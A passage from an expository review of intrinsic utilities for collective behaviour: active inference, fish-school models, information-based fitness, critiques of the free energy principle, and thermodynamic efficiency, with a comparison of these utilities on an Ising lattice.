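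Predictive information fits this scheme as the mutual information between the next few readings and the few after those. For empowerment, the agent scores its next actions by the empowerment it would have after taking them. Biehl and colleagues also include knowledge seeking, the information that future readings would give about the parameters. Some later versions of expected free energy contain this as a third term. Biehl and colleagues remark that one could add the preference term to any of these utilities, so a hybrid form of empowerment is as easy to define as active inference. Active inference is therefore a hybrid because of the preference term, which can be removed, and not because of its method of inference.

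They also could not find or build a generative model for which ordinary variational inference leads exactly to the active inference that Friston and others defined in 2015. The quantity an agent minimises in that version is not strictly a variational free energy, because the parameters the agent adjusts appear both in its belief and in the model to which it fits that belief. The agent's tendency to choose actions with low expected free energy is an extra assumption in the model and does not follow from good inference alone.

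The way an agent turns scores into actions is a further choice, and it can change the behaviour a great deal. The earlier robot that preferred to spend nine days in ten at its charging dock never leaves the dock if it always takes the best action. In the version that Biehl and colleagues reconstruct, the agent instead picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma G(a)},$$

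where $G$ is in nats. If each place gives a definite reading, $e^{-G}$ is 0.9 for the dock and 0.1 for anywhere else. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot leaves one day in ten, exactly as it prefers. With $\gamma = 2$, it leaves about one day in 82. Hafner and colleagues' view that active inference maximises the preferred probability instead of matching it thus seems right for large $\gamma$ but not in general.

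The shared scheme requires a lot of computation. An exact calculation sums over every possible history of the world. With ten possible states, there are $10^{20}$ histories after 20 steps. Approximate beliefs avoid this sum, but the computation needed to look ahead still grows exponentially with the horizon. Biehl and colleagues left a numerical comparison of the utilities to later work.

### A school of fish that expects a certain distance

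*Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) applied active inference to a simulated school. Each agent tracks the average distance to its neighbours in four sectors of its field of view. It senses this distance and its rate of change, both with noise. Its generative model assumes that the distance tends to return to a fixed value $\eta$.

The agent reduces its variational free energy by updating its beliefs and by turning. With a single sector, its heading $\mathbf{v}$ changes according to

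$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \pi\,(y' - \mu')\,\Delta\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

Here $y'$ is the rate at which the distance seems to be growing, $\mu'$ is the rate the agent expects, and $\Delta\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ points towards the neighbours. The precision $\pi$ is how reliable the agent considers its observations. The agent turns towards its neighbours if they move away faster than expected, and away from them if they approach faster than expected.

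Older models of schooling usually include attraction and repulsion as separate forces. Here both come from one prediction error that changes sign. Unlike the particles of Vicsek and colleagues, the agents also have no rule for aligning with their neighbours. They respond to neighbours' headings only through changes in distance, which Heins and colleagues say is consistent with experiments on two species of fish.

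Groups of 50 agents produced several kinds of motion. In some runs they travelled together in one direction, in others they milled around a common centre, and in others they moved in a disordered way. To see what determines the pattern, Heins and colleagues varied two beliefs about sensory noise, its precision $\Gamma$ and its smoothness $\lambda$ over time, with 500 runs for each combination. The two beliefs set the weight of a prediction error,

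$$\pi = 2\Gamma\lambda^2,$$

so doubling the smoothness makes the agent respond four times as strongly.

Increasing either belief turned travelling groups into milling ones. At very high values the groups became more aligned again, but they tended to break up at both very high and very low values. Cohesive groups therefore required an intermediate level of confidence in the senses. Heins and colleagues excluded runs in which a group broke up, so their averages for alignment and milling describe only the groups that stayed together.

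Milling also shows that a group can settle into a pattern that doesn't minimise its members' surprise. Apart from random noise, the rule makes an agent turn only while it has a prediction error, and an agent in a mill turns constantly, so it keeps having prediction errors. In a group travelling straight ahead at the expected distance, the errors could vanish. Each agent reduces its own surprise while its neighbours do the same, and the resulting pattern need not be the one with the least surprise for all of them.

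Heins and colleagues say that the collective patterns emerge without explicit rules or goals in the individual agents, and it is true that nothing in an agent's model refers to milling or to a common direction. But the agents act to bring about the expected distance $\eta$, so it is in practice a goal. The paper's example of disordered motion used half the usual value of $\eta$, a weaker expected return to it, and a higher smoothness. Changing either the target or the agents' confidence in their senses can therefore affect the group's order.

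In a second experiment, some of the 30 agents were informed, meaning that they also expected their distance to a particular place to shrink to zero. The group reached this place more often when more of its members were informed, and when the agents gave a moderate weight, or precision, to observations of their neighbours. Agents that gave these observations too much weight failed to respond to the informed members, while too little weight tended to break up the group, so that only the informed members arrived.

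In a third experiment, agents could also learn how smooth their sensory noise was, about a tenth as fast as they updated their other beliefs. Heins and colleagues then gave between 1 and 25 of the 50 agents false prediction errors that imitated an approaching object. Groups that learned turned more sharply than groups that did not, and the size of their turn better reflected how many members had received the false errors.

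Heins and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. The model nearly guarantees that agents stay together, since it gives them a target distance, but the switch from travelling to milling as they give more weight to sensory input is much less obvious.

### Fitness as a good model of the environment

An active-inference agent can change the world to fit a target. In *Information-based fitness and the emergence of criticality in living systems*, Hidalgo, Grilli and colleagues (2014) reverse this, with agents that change themselves to fit the world. Their example is a bacterium that switches its genes on and off. Each environmental source, such as a certain temperature or acidity, has a probability distribution over the patterns of active genes that would suit it. The bacterium's own gene network has another distribution, over the patterns that it actually produces. The bacterium's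 loss is the divergence

$$D(P_{\text{source}}\,\|\,P_{\text{internal}}),$$

and its fitness is higher the smaller this loss is on average across the sources.

In the simulations, fitter agents had more offspring, which inherited their parameters with small mutations. One of these parameters set whether the agent's internal network was ordered or disordered. When all the sources were similar, the population settled on whatever value suited those sources. When the sources varied enough, the population moved close to the critical point. Hidalgo and colleagues considered whether the varied environments were already critical, which would have made the result trivial. Some showed a statistical sign of criticality, but simple varied environments without that sign led to the same outcome.

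The result was more precise when the agents were one another's environment. In a population of 100 agents, two at a time had to represent each other, and the one with the smaller loss was more likely to reproduce. Hidalgo and colleagues tried three starting populations, one with a broad mixture of agents, one with ordered agents and one with disordered agents, and all three converged on the critical point.

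This happens because the divergence is asymmetric. Write $D(\alpha|\beta)$ for the loss of an agent with parameter $\beta$ that represents a source with parameter $\alpha$. For two agents whose parameters differ by a small amount $\delta$,

$$D(\beta+\delta\,|\,\beta) - D(\beta\,|\,\beta+\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{6}\,\chi'(\beta)\,\delta^3,$$

where $\chi$ is the susceptibility, which measures how strongly an agent's distribution responds to a change in the parameter, and $\chi'$ is its slope. The agent with the higher susceptibility has the smaller loss. In an interacting system with a continuous transition, the susceptibility peaks at the critical point, so selection leads there.

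The fair coin and the nine-in-ten coin show the same asymmetry, since the fair coin loses less by representing the biased one than the other way round. But a coin has no critical point and is most susceptible when it is fair, so a population of coins under this selection would evolve towards complete disorder. The utility therefore favours responsiveness, and leads to criticality only if the agents' internal networks have a critical point that mutations can reach.

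Hidalgo and colleagues' model closely parallels Carcamo and Lynn's fitting of Ising models to brain recordings, except that selection does the fitting. The agents end up near the critical point for much the same reason as the fitted Ising models did. Being there gives the agents an advantage, but a researcher's fit to data does not show that a brain gains one.

The critical point here is in each agent's internal state, not in the group's arrangement. A group of near-critical agents is not necessarily near-critical, so the result alone does not explain critical flocks. Hidalgo and colleagues say that their evolutionary rules are efficient ways to optimise fitness and need not resemble real evolution.

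### Whether preferences can explain anything

Active inference raises the same worry as Hafner and colleagues' scheme, that it excludes no behaviour if one picks the target to match. If a school spends 70% of its time travelling and 30% milling, a preferred distribution of 70:30 gives it zero risk.

Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because preferences affect only part of expected free energy. Suppose that action A gives the first reading 90% of the time, action C gives it 10% of the time, and under either action the reading reveals the state of the world. Action B gives each reading half of the time through pure sensor noise. B's pragmatic value is always halfway between those of A and C, so at least one of them matches or exceeds it, and both are more informative. An agent that always takes the best action would therefore never choose B, whatever it preferred.

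But a researcher who can also choose the agent's beliefs can avoid this limit. If the agent believes that all three actions are equally ambiguous, a flat preference makes B the best action. Expected free energy therefore predicts behaviour only once someone has fixed both the preference and the model.

Supporters of the free energy principle could reply that the preference is not a free choice. The principle holds that any system that keeps itself apart from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring their state. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, describe the goal states of such a system as those given by its steady state, the long-run distribution of the states it occupies. However, the preference then only summarizes what the system does, so it can't also explain why the system does it. The reply also depends on the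 derivation of the principle, which several researchers have disputed.

The derivation divides a noisy system into internal, external, sensory and active states. The sensory and active states form a boundary, or "Markov blanket", between the internal and external states. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that some papers define this boundary by requiring that the internal and external states do not influence each other directly, while others require that they are statistically independent given the state of the boundary. Counterexamples show that neither condition implies the other.

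They also give a counterexample to the original free energy lemma, the step that rewrites the system's motion as a descent on free energy. The lemma assumes a belief about the external states that depends only on the internal states. If the belief may also depend on the sensory and active states, the lemma becomes trivially true, because the belief can be set equal to the true conditional distribution. This closely resembles the objection about preferences, since a belief that can be chosen freely enough will fit any system.

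Responding to an early draft, Friston and colleagues wrote that some of the observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They said the principle applies only where both conditions on the boundary hold, and accepted that early formulations had not made this explicit.

Aguilera and colleagues examined the simplest suitable case, linear systems with weak connections, and found that the conditions hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. The connections between an agent and its environment must be symmetric in a way that is highly unusual for living things.

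They also found that, even where the conditions hold, the derivation describes how a system changes on average for a given state of the boundary, but not its actual course, which also depends on its history. In their simulations, the actual course diverged from the average even with very little noise. They compare this with evolution, where knowing that a population maximises its fitness on average does little to predict what one animal will do next.

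In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) responded that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted how surprise and variational free energy relate, particularly where each reaches its minimum. The two also said the critique had improved the field's understanding of the free energy principle and its scope.

These criticisms do not refute models such as the fish school of Heins and colleagues. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai say that their results do not affect work that assumes from the outset that an agent minimises free energy, and Friston and colleagues agree that such applications are outside the dispute. Some of the critics use these models themselves. Martin Biehl led the work that put other utilities into active inference, and Beren Millidge co-wrote both the critique with Aguilera and the school model. But Aguilera and colleagues note that much of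 the intellectual support for active inference comes from the free energy principle. Without that support, the claim that a real flock minimises expected free energy needs evidence from that flock.

Heins and colleagues suggest collecting some of it by estimating, from recorded movements, which generative model best accounts for an animal's behaviour. Researchers could properly test the preference by estimating the expected distance from undisturbed swimming, keeping it fixed, and then predicting how the school turns when a predator approaches. Information-based fitness leaves them less room for adjustment because the target comes from the environment, but they still have to decide which features of the environment the agent must represent.

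## Thermodynamic efficiency as a utility

None of the utilities so far includes the energy that a group uses to become ordered. Predictive information, empowerment and expected free energy are all amounts of information, so a flock that gains one bit using little energy gets the same score as a flock that uses a lot. Mikhail Prokopenko, Qianyang Chen, Emanuele Crosato and Ramil Nigmatullin see this as a serious omission. They propose thermodynamic efficiency instead, which is the reduction in a system's entropy per unit of work.

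Chen and Prokopenko start from scarcity, arguing that organisms that achieve the same coordination with less energy have more left for survival and reproduction. Similarly, they argue that with a fixed energy budget, a group does better the more coordination it achieves. They extend the argument to people, who use mental shortcuts to save effort for other tasks, and to societies that have to plan for a crisis with limited resources. A utility that leaves out energy gives the same value to two ways of reaching the same order, although natural selection presumably favors the one that uses less energy.

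This is a good reason to include an energy term. The definition of work determines whether that term measures energy an animal actually uses.

### Order per unit of work

The efficiency of a heat engine is the useful work it does divided by the energy it takes in. An engine that takes in 100 joules and does 40 joules of work has an efficiency of 0.4, and the second law of thermodynamics keeps this figure below 1. Thermodynamic efficiency, as Chen and Prokopenko use the term, instead compares work with the order it produces. Suppose someone slightly changes a control parameter $\theta$, such as the strength with which birds align. The change involves some work $W$ and also alters the entropy $S$ of the group's configuration. The efficiency is

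$$\eta(\theta) = \frac{-dS/d\theta}{d\langle\beta W\rangle/d\theta}.$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over configurations. The factor $\beta$ divides the work by the system's thermal energy, which makes $\eta$ a pure number when entropy is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). $\eta$ can exceed 1 and can even be infinite. It describes a change rather than a state, so it depends on how much entropy the next small change removes, however ordered the system already is.

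The definition assumes a quasi-static change, one slow enough for the system to stay in equilibrium throughout. The work then equals the change in thermodynamic free energy, which is the minimum needed to make the change. A faster change, such as a startled flock tightening within a second, would require more work.

In a magnet, this work is physical energy. Flocks and cities have no known energy function, so researchers borrow an approach from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 derived the formulas of statistical physics by inferring a probability distribution from a few known averages. For a flock, this gives "generalised" work, which is calculated from the probabilities of different configurations and is distinct from the energy the birds burn in flight.

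### From work to Fisher information

Nobody can directly measure the work of changing how strongly birds align. Crosato, Spinney and colleagues (2017), in *Thermodynamics and computation during collective motion near criticality*, therefore calculated it from Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to a parameter:

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \sum_x p(x;\theta)\left(\frac{d\ln p(x;\theta)}{d\theta}\right)^2.$$

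If the parameter is a coin's probability of heads, the Fisher information is 4 for a fair coin and 11.1 for one that lands heads nine times in ten. The same small change in the probability is easier to detect in the biased coin, because its tosses vary less.

The derivation begins with the equilibrium probability of a configuration $x$,

$$p(x;\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta X(x)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Here $X(x)$ is some overall property of the configuration, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a flock, $X$ could be the number of neighbouring pairs that face the same way minus the number that don't. The slope of $\ln Z$ is the average of $X$, so $d\ln p/d\theta = X - \langle X\rangle$. The Fisher information is the average square of this deviation, which is the variance of $X$:

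$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(X) = \frac{d\langle X\rangle}{d\theta} = \frac{d^2\ln Z}{d\theta^2}.$$

The free energy, in units of thermal energy, is $-\ln Z$. Since the work of a slow change equals the change in free energy, the Fisher information is, apart from its sign, the second derivative of the work. Adding it up from a point $\theta^*$ where a small change involves no work gives the first derivative, which is the denominator of the efficiency:

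$$\eta(\theta) = \frac{-dS/d\theta}{\left|\int_{\theta^*}^{\theta}\mathcal{I}(\theta')\,d\theta'\right|}.$$

The point $\theta^*$ is the zero-response point. The entropy is $S = \ln Z - \theta\langle X\rangle$, so the numerator is $\theta\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Once $\theta^*$ is known, a researcher can estimate everything in the formula by observing the group at a series of parameter values.

Suppose two birds each face left or right, and $X$ is 1 if they face the same way and −1 if they don't. Then $\langle X\rangle = \tanh\theta$. Counting work from $\theta^* = 0$ gives an efficiency of $2\theta/\sinh 2\theta$, which is close to 1 when the birds hardly influence each other, 0.55 at $\theta = 1$ and 0.15 at $\theta = 2$. The efficiency has no peak at an intermediate strength because two birds have no phase transition. Counting work from perfect alignment instead gives $\theta(1+\tanh\theta)$,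 which rises without limit as $\theta$ increases.

The results differ because the probabilities do not determine the work. One could assign agreeing and disagreeing birds energies of $-\theta$ and $+\theta$, or of 0 and $2\theta$, and the birds would behave identically. Under the first assignment, strengthening the alignment lowers the average energy, so the pair releases work as it becomes ordered, whereas under the second it takes work. Whether ordering the pair takes work therefore depends on a convention that observing the birds cannot settle.

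Published calculations use both conventions. Crosato and colleagues count from perfect alignment, where extra alignment strength has no further effect. The most recent generalisation counts from the point where the average of $X$ is zero. For a magnet, physics supplies the energy function, which settles the choice of convention, but the choice remains open for a flock, and this seems to be a gap in the argument that efficiency accounts for costs.

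### Several parameters and an observer

Real groups can adjust more than one thing, such as how closely members follow one another and how strongly they respond to an outside cue. Chen, Ay and Prokopenko (2026), in *Generalising thermodynamic efficiency of interactions*, extend the measure to any number of control parameters $\lambda_i$, each with its own observable $X_i$. They write the probability of a configuration as proportional to $e^{-\sum_i\lambda_iX_i}$, with a minus sign. The efficiency of changing $\lambda_j$ is then

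$$\eta(\lambda_j) = -\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)}{\langle X_j\rangle}.$$

The covariance measures how much two observables fluctuate together. The numerator is the change in entropy, which now includes the effect of $\lambda_j$ on every observable, and the denominator is the work. With one parameter, the formula reduces to the one for two birds with $\theta^* = 0$. This form can be calculated from the fluctuations at a single setting, and Chen and colleagues find it more robust in simulations than the other forms.

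They also use it to give efficiency a second meaning, as a measure of how well an observer could infer the group's hidden parameters from its visible behaviour. Large fluctuations make this inference easier, because if $\theta$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, the average of $X$ shifts by $\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\delta$, while the standard deviation of $X$ is only $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$. With a variance of 4, $\theta$ has to change by 0.5 to shift the average by one standard deviation, but with a variance of 100 a change of 0.1 is enough.

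The same effect complicates the evidence from mouse brains, because it pushes fitted models towards a phase transition. A model fitted to a large, correlated flock would probably have a high thermodynamic efficiency for this reason alone, even if efficiency had never benefited the birds.

When several parameters change at once, Chen and colleagues define a directional efficiency, the entropy reduction per unit of work along a chosen combination $v$ of changes:

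$$\eta_v = \frac{-D_vS}{D_v\langle\beta W\rangle}.$$

$D_v$ is the rate of change in that direction. They show that entropy falls fastest, relative to how much the distribution changes, when all the parameters grow in proportion, which has the same effect as cooling the system. The fastest direction isn't necessarily the most efficient, since it may also require a lot of work. In many complex systems, a few combinations of parameters have large effects and the rest hardly matter. Efficiency tends to be high along those few combinations.

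Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the efficiency depends on the choice of observables and parameters and on the measurement resolution. In the two-bird example, an observer who records only one bird sees it face each way half the time at every $\theta$, and so finds no gain in order. They still regard efficiency as an intrinsic utility that guides the system independently of any observer. That position requires some fact about the group that determines the right description of it, and they do not identify one. Being easy to read also doesn't obviously benefit a flock, since predators such as hawks could read it too.

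### The principle of super-efficiency

Chen and Prokopenko generalise from these ideas to a "principle of super-efficiency", according to which collective systems organise themselves to gain the most predictability per unit of work, and this maximum occurs at the critical regime. They propose that the principle explains why so many flocks, colonies and brains appear to be near a critical point.

However, efficiency measures how much order the next small change gains per unit of work, and a high value is normally a reason to continue. Suppose that strengthening the alignment takes work, that each nat of order is worth one unit of work to a flock, and that $\eta$ rises to 5 at the transition and then falls. At the peak, a small amount of additional work yields order worth five times as much. The flock should keep strengthening its alignment until $\eta$ has dropped to 1, somewhere in the ordered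 phase. A flock that weighed the benefits of order against the work required would therefore continue past the critical point.

A better defence is that many groups have to change how ordered they are repeatedly. A school of fish might tighten up when a predator approaches and loosen when it needs to search for food. Such adjustments take the least work at the peak, so efficiency measures responsiveness, much like the susceptibility that drove the simulated bacteria of the information-based fitness model towards criticality. Chen and Prokopenko point out that it also has the usual drawback of responsiveness, which is that a small decrease in alignment can disrupt coherent motion where a small increase would create a lot of order.

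### A magnet, a flock, a city and an epidemic

The principle has its firmest support in the Curie–Weiss magnet, in which every spin interacts equally with every other. Nigmatullin and Prokopenko (2019), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of interactions in self-organizing systems*, solved this case exactly. If $F$ is the free energy and $T$ the temperature, the entropy is $-\partial F/\partial T$, and the order parameter that belongs to a control parameter $\theta$ is $\psi = -\partial F/\partial\theta$. Taking the two derivatives in the opposite order shows that $\partial S/\partial\theta = \partial\psi/\partial T$. The efficiency, here per unit of energy, becomes

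$$\eta = -\frac{1}{k_B}\,\frac{1}{\psi}\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial T},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is the proportional rate at which the order parameter shrinks as the temperature rises. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the order parameter follows $\psi = a|T-T_c|^b$. The constant $a$ cancels, leaving

$$\eta = \frac{b}{k_B|T-T_c|}.$$

Halving the distance from the critical temperature doubles the efficiency, and at $T_c$ it is infinite. When the control parameter is an external magnetic field, $b$ is ½. Above $T_c$ the magnet has no magnetisation without a field, so the efficiency is zero divided by zero. Nigmatullin and Prokopenko add a very weak constant field to make the efficiency well defined, and it is then twice the efficiency at the same distance below $T_c$. They find the same inverse law when they vary the coupling strength instead of the temperature.

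With coupling as the control parameter, the efficiency of the ordered magnet becomes infinite at the critical point, because the work falls to zero there while the entropy keeps changing at a finite rate. This happens because the model has no local structure. In a lattice where each spin responds only to its nearest neighbours, neighbours already tend to agree at the critical point, so the work does not vanish there.

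Crosato and colleagues simulated a flock of 512 particles in three dimensions. Each particle's direction depended on the directions of a fixed number of nearest neighbours, random noise, and a force that held the group together. They varied the alignment strength from 0.001 to 0.2 and the number of neighbours from 1 to 30, with 100 runs for each combination. With 20 neighbours, the particles began to travel together at an alignment strength of about 0.075, and the efficiency peaked at the same strength. With half as many neighbours, the transition required about twice the alignment strength.

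The entropy in the simulation was calculated from the directions of single particles relative to those around them, grouped into 4-degree bins. However, the link between Fisher information and work holds for the probabilities of whole configurations. Single directions capture some of the local alignment but leave out correlations over longer distances, which matter most near a transition. The simulation shows clearly that order increases abruptly at a particular alignment strength, but it is weaker evidence about the work involved.

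*On critical dynamics and thermodynamic efficiency of urban transformations* (Crosato, Nigmatullin and Prokopenko, 2018) applied the measure to a model of Greater Sydney with 270 residential areas. People in the model weigh the attractiveness of a suburb against the cost of commuting. Suburbs where residents have more to spend gain services, which makes those suburbs more attractive. The control parameter is the "social disposition", the weight people give to attractiveness. At low values the population is spread fairly evenly, and at high values it gathers around several centres.

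The Fisher information peaked at a social disposition of 0.51. Efficiency was very low while the city sprawled, rose towards the transition and then slowly declined, with a smaller second peak. However, a social disposition of 0.43 best matched the 2011 census, and efficiency there was only in the middle of its range. Crosato and colleagues reasonably describe the city as close to the transition, but it is not at the maximum that the principle predicts. One city can't refute a general tendency, but of these four models this one best shows where a real system lies, and the result does not support the principle.

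For epidemics, Harding, Nigmatullin and Prokopenko (2018), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of contagions*, modelled a disease that people can catch repeatedly. If $r$ of a person's contacts are infected, the person catches the disease in the next time step with probability

$$1-(1-\nu)^r,$$

where the control parameter $\nu$ is the chance of transmission per contact. Efficiency peaked at the epidemic threshold, the transmission probability above which the disease persists in the population, as Nigmatullin and Prokopenko report.

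To obtain explicit formulas, Harding and colleagues assumed that the number of infected people is independent of the number of contacts between infected and healthy people. This can't be exactly right, because if everyone in a population of $V$ people meets everyone else, $I$ infected people always have $I(V-I)$ such contacts. The researchers therefore checked the formulas against simulations. Also, $\nu$ does not simply multiply an observable, as $\theta$ does in the derivation, so adding up Fisher information over $\nu$ gives only a proxy for the work.

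It is also unclear who benefits from the peak in this case. Chen and Prokopenko say the peak provides a utility both to public-health measures, which lower transmission, and to the pathogen, which evolves to raise it. If the same number is equally good for a disease and the campaign against it, it seems better to treat that number as a measure of how easily the system changes than as a benefit to anyone in particular.

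### Groups that never reach equilibrium

All four models assume equilibrium or near-equilibrium, but living groups constantly use energy. *Thermodynamic efficiency of self-organisation in nonequilibrium steady states* covers two models under constant driving. In one, the persistent Ising model, each spin flip has an extra energy penalty or incentive that does not depend on the neighbouring spins. An incentive of 4 energy units raises the coupling at the transition from 0.44 to 1.23, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 0.22. In each case the efficiency peaks near the new transition.

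In the active Ising model, particles carry a spin, align with others at the same site and hop preferentially in the direction of their spin. As the coupling increases, a dense band of aligned particles forms at about 1.59, and a uniform flock replaces it at about 2.3. The efficiency peaks where the band appears and has only a kink where the uniform flock forms. As in the flock of Vicsek and colleagues, the transition at which the band appears is not continuous. An efficiency peak can therefore occur wherever order increases abruptly, and does not by itself indicate a critical point.

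The covariance formula fails when the system is driven. It overestimates the peak efficiency of the persistent Ising model when the driving encourages flips, because the extra fluctuations do not reflect a greater capacity to become ordered. It underestimates the peak when the driving suppresses flips. An observer who measured only a living group's fluctuations could therefore misjudge its efficiency, and would have to change a parameter to find the true value.

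A driven group also uses energy to maintain its order when no parameter is changing, and $\eta$ leaves this energy out. According to *The nonequilibrium thermodynamics of flocking of active spins*, the energy that the active Ising model dissipates to keep its spins aligned is greatest at the flocking transition. In the 2026 calculations for the same model, total dissipation also peaks where the band appears. In the persistent Ising model with an incentive of 4, dissipation instead peaks before the transition, at a coupling of about 0.98, and then drops sharply.

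In the active model, the point where changing the order takes the least work is also where staying put takes the most energy. For a bird that flies for hours, the energy needed to stay there could easily matter more than the work of an occasional adjustment. Since the main complaint about the other utilities was that they ignore the energy order requires, this is probably the most serious problem for efficiency when judged by its own standard.

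The calculations for driven systems also assume identical agents, constant driving and a group that has had time to settle. They need an energy function for the whole group, which doesn't exist if one bird follows another that ignores it. The work would then have to be calculated another way.

### Starlings, ants and brains

Chen and Prokopenko also cite studies of natural groups. In starling flocks, fluctuations in the birds' speed and velocity are correlated over distances with no typical length (scale-free correlations), as at a critical point. In separate experiments, Friman and colleagues found that starlings use less energy flying in small groups than alone, especially if they keep consistent positions behind a leader. Chen and Prokopenko conclude that flocks combine predictability with energy savings near a critical regime.

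The two findings describe different kinds of order. A few birds in steady positions behind a leader form a stable arrangement, whereas a small disturbance can reorganise a near-critical flock. If steady positions save energy, this might even be a reason for a flock to stay away from the critical point.

Pharaoh's ants switch between disordered and ordered foraging, and ant colonies show other signs of criticality. Ants also move faster in larger groups. Porfiri and colleagues explained how social interactions could make energy use per ant fall as a colony grows. But a continuing fall would favour larger colonies in general, rather than the particular size at which foraging becomes ordered.

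In the rat cortex, neurons' responses to a stimulus have less entropy once the neurons have adapted to it. The energy part of the argument comes from a simulation by Takagi, in which networks that minimised the ratio of activity cost to wiring cost developed hubs and clusters like those of real brains. This ratio contains no term for the order gained.

Chen and Prokopenko acknowledge that no single study fully justifies the principle. None of these studies measured the ratio, and the findings about order and energy come from different experiments. To combine these findings, Chen and Prokopenko treat differences between groups, such as solo and group flight, as if they were changes in a control parameter, and the energy that animals save as if it were the work of making that change. But the energy a starling saves in flight is energy it would otherwise use to keep flying, and the formula doesn't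 include that ongoing use.

A more direct test would measure both quantities in the same animals during the same change. For example, researchers could make a school of fish swim closer together by raising the perceived risk of predators, then record the changes in the entropy of their headings and in their oxygen use. Repeating this at several densities would show whether the gain in order per unit of energy peaks at some density, and whether undisturbed schools stay near it.

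How close animal groups are to a critical point is also uncertain. Romanczuk and Daniels describe an emerging view in which criticality is less important as an optimum. If the best distance from the transition depends on circumstances, as it seems to for fish in safe and dangerous waters, selection can't favour only a utility that always peaks at the transition. That utility could still be one benefit among several, with its weight depending on how often the group has to reorganise.

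### A benefit without a mechanism

Chen and Prokopenko leave it to theories such as self-organised criticality to explain how groups reach a critical point. This is reasonable for a magnet in a laboratory, where someone adjusts the temperature. But for animals, a benefit can explain behaviour only if evolution or learning responds to it, and no member can detect the efficiency of the whole group.

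In Klamser and Romanczuk's simulations, selection on individual prey drove them away from the critical point that was best for their flock. Selection could also drive a real flock away from the transition, even if its thermodynamic efficiency were highest there, unless the birds that kept it there also left more offspring than their neighbours.

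## Do the measures favour the same degree of order?

The evidence for each utility comes mostly from a different kind of system: wheeled robots for predictive information, mazes for empowerment, and magnets and cities for thermodynamic efficiency. We can only tell whether the utilities favour the same degree of order by calculating them all on the same system. Chen and Prokopenko did this on the Ising lattice, treating each spin as an agent that senses its own energy and either flips or stays as it is.

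The simulations used a 50 by 50 lattice of spins with wrap-around edges, and increased the coupling strength $J$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.02. Each value of $J$ had 100 runs, and each run settled for 20 million steps (8,000 per spin) before measurements were taken over the next 200,000. The full set was run under both the Glauber and Metropolis flipping rules. The question is where $J$ would end up if it evolved with each utility in turn as its fitness function.

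| Utility | Best coupling, Glauber | Best coupling, Metropolis |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive information | Near the critical point | As close to zero as possible |
| Empowerment | Strong | Strong |
| Negative free energy | Strong | Strong |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | Near the critical point | Near the critical point |

The utilities favour different degrees of order. Chen and Prokopenko conclude that efficiency is the best candidate for explaining criticality, because it alone peaks near the critical point under both rules. The lattice is simple enough to check most of these results by hand, and doing so supports some better than others.

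### Predictive information without any order

A spin's energy depends on how many of its four neighbours agree with it, so its sensor has five possible values. When $J$ is very small, the spins are nearly independent, and the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 neighbours agreeing are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 in 16, which gives the reading an entropy of 2.03 bits.

Each step updates only one spin and leaves its neighbours unchanged. If the spin flips, the number of its four neighbours that it agrees with changes from k to 4 − k, so three becomes one and two stays two. Under Metropolis updating, a weakly coupled spin flips on practically every turn, so the number before the turn determines the number after it. The predictable information is therefore the full 2.03 bits, the highest value the lattice reaches at any coupling.

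Under Glauber updating, the same spin's update is in effect a fair coin toss. The toss adds 1 bit of uncertainty in the 10 cases out of 16 where the split is uneven. Averaged over all 16 cases, it adds 0.625 bits, which leaves 1.41 bits.

A lattice with no collective order can thus have the highest predictive information. Each Metropolis spin flips back and forth regularly, and its sensor readings vary because of the accidental arrangement of its neighbours. The score collapses at exactly $J = 0$, where every energy is zero and the sensor shows a single value. Mutual information does not depend on how far apart two readings are, so at $J = 0.0001$ the distinction between energies that differ by 0.0002 still counts fully towards the score. Any realistic sensor noise would remove this contribution.

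For stronger coupling, one needs to know how often the neighbours split four–nil, three–one and two–two. The simulation provides estimates, but for an infinite lattice the answer follows from known correlations between nearby spins. Call these three chances $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let $M$ be the sum of the four neighbouring spins. At the critical point, the average product of two spins is $1/\sqrt2$ for neighbours, $2/\pi$ for spins diagonally opposite each other, and $1-4/\pi^2$ for spins two sites apart in a row. The average of $M^2$ is therefore

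$$16a+4b = 4+8\cdot\tfrac{2}{\pi}+4\left(1-\tfrac{4}{\pi^2}\right)\approx 11.47.$$

The chance of each direction of the central spin, given its neighbours, supplies a second equation:

$$4a\tanh 4J_c+2b\tanh 2J_c = \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}.$$

The solution is $a = 0.651$ and $b = 0.264$, which leaves $c = 0.085$. The same method works at other couplings, though the formulas for the correlations are longer. It gives the following values, which are not in Chen and Prokopenko's paper.

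| Coupling $J$ | Neighbours split 4–0 / 3–1 / 2–2 | Predictive information, Glauber | Predictive information, Metropolis | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 12.5% / 50% / 37.5% | 1.41 bits | 2.03 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 0.30 | 27% / 47% / 26% | 1.53 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 0.4407 (critical) | 65% / 26% / 8.5% | 1.21 bits | 1.22 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Very strong | 100% / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

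Under the Glauber rule, a spin's new direction depends on its neighbours and not on its old direction. The old reading therefore shows how the neighbours are split but not which side the spin will be on, so the predictive information in the Glauber column is the entropy of the split. This entropy is highest when the three kinds of split are about equally common, which happens at a coupling of about 0.33.

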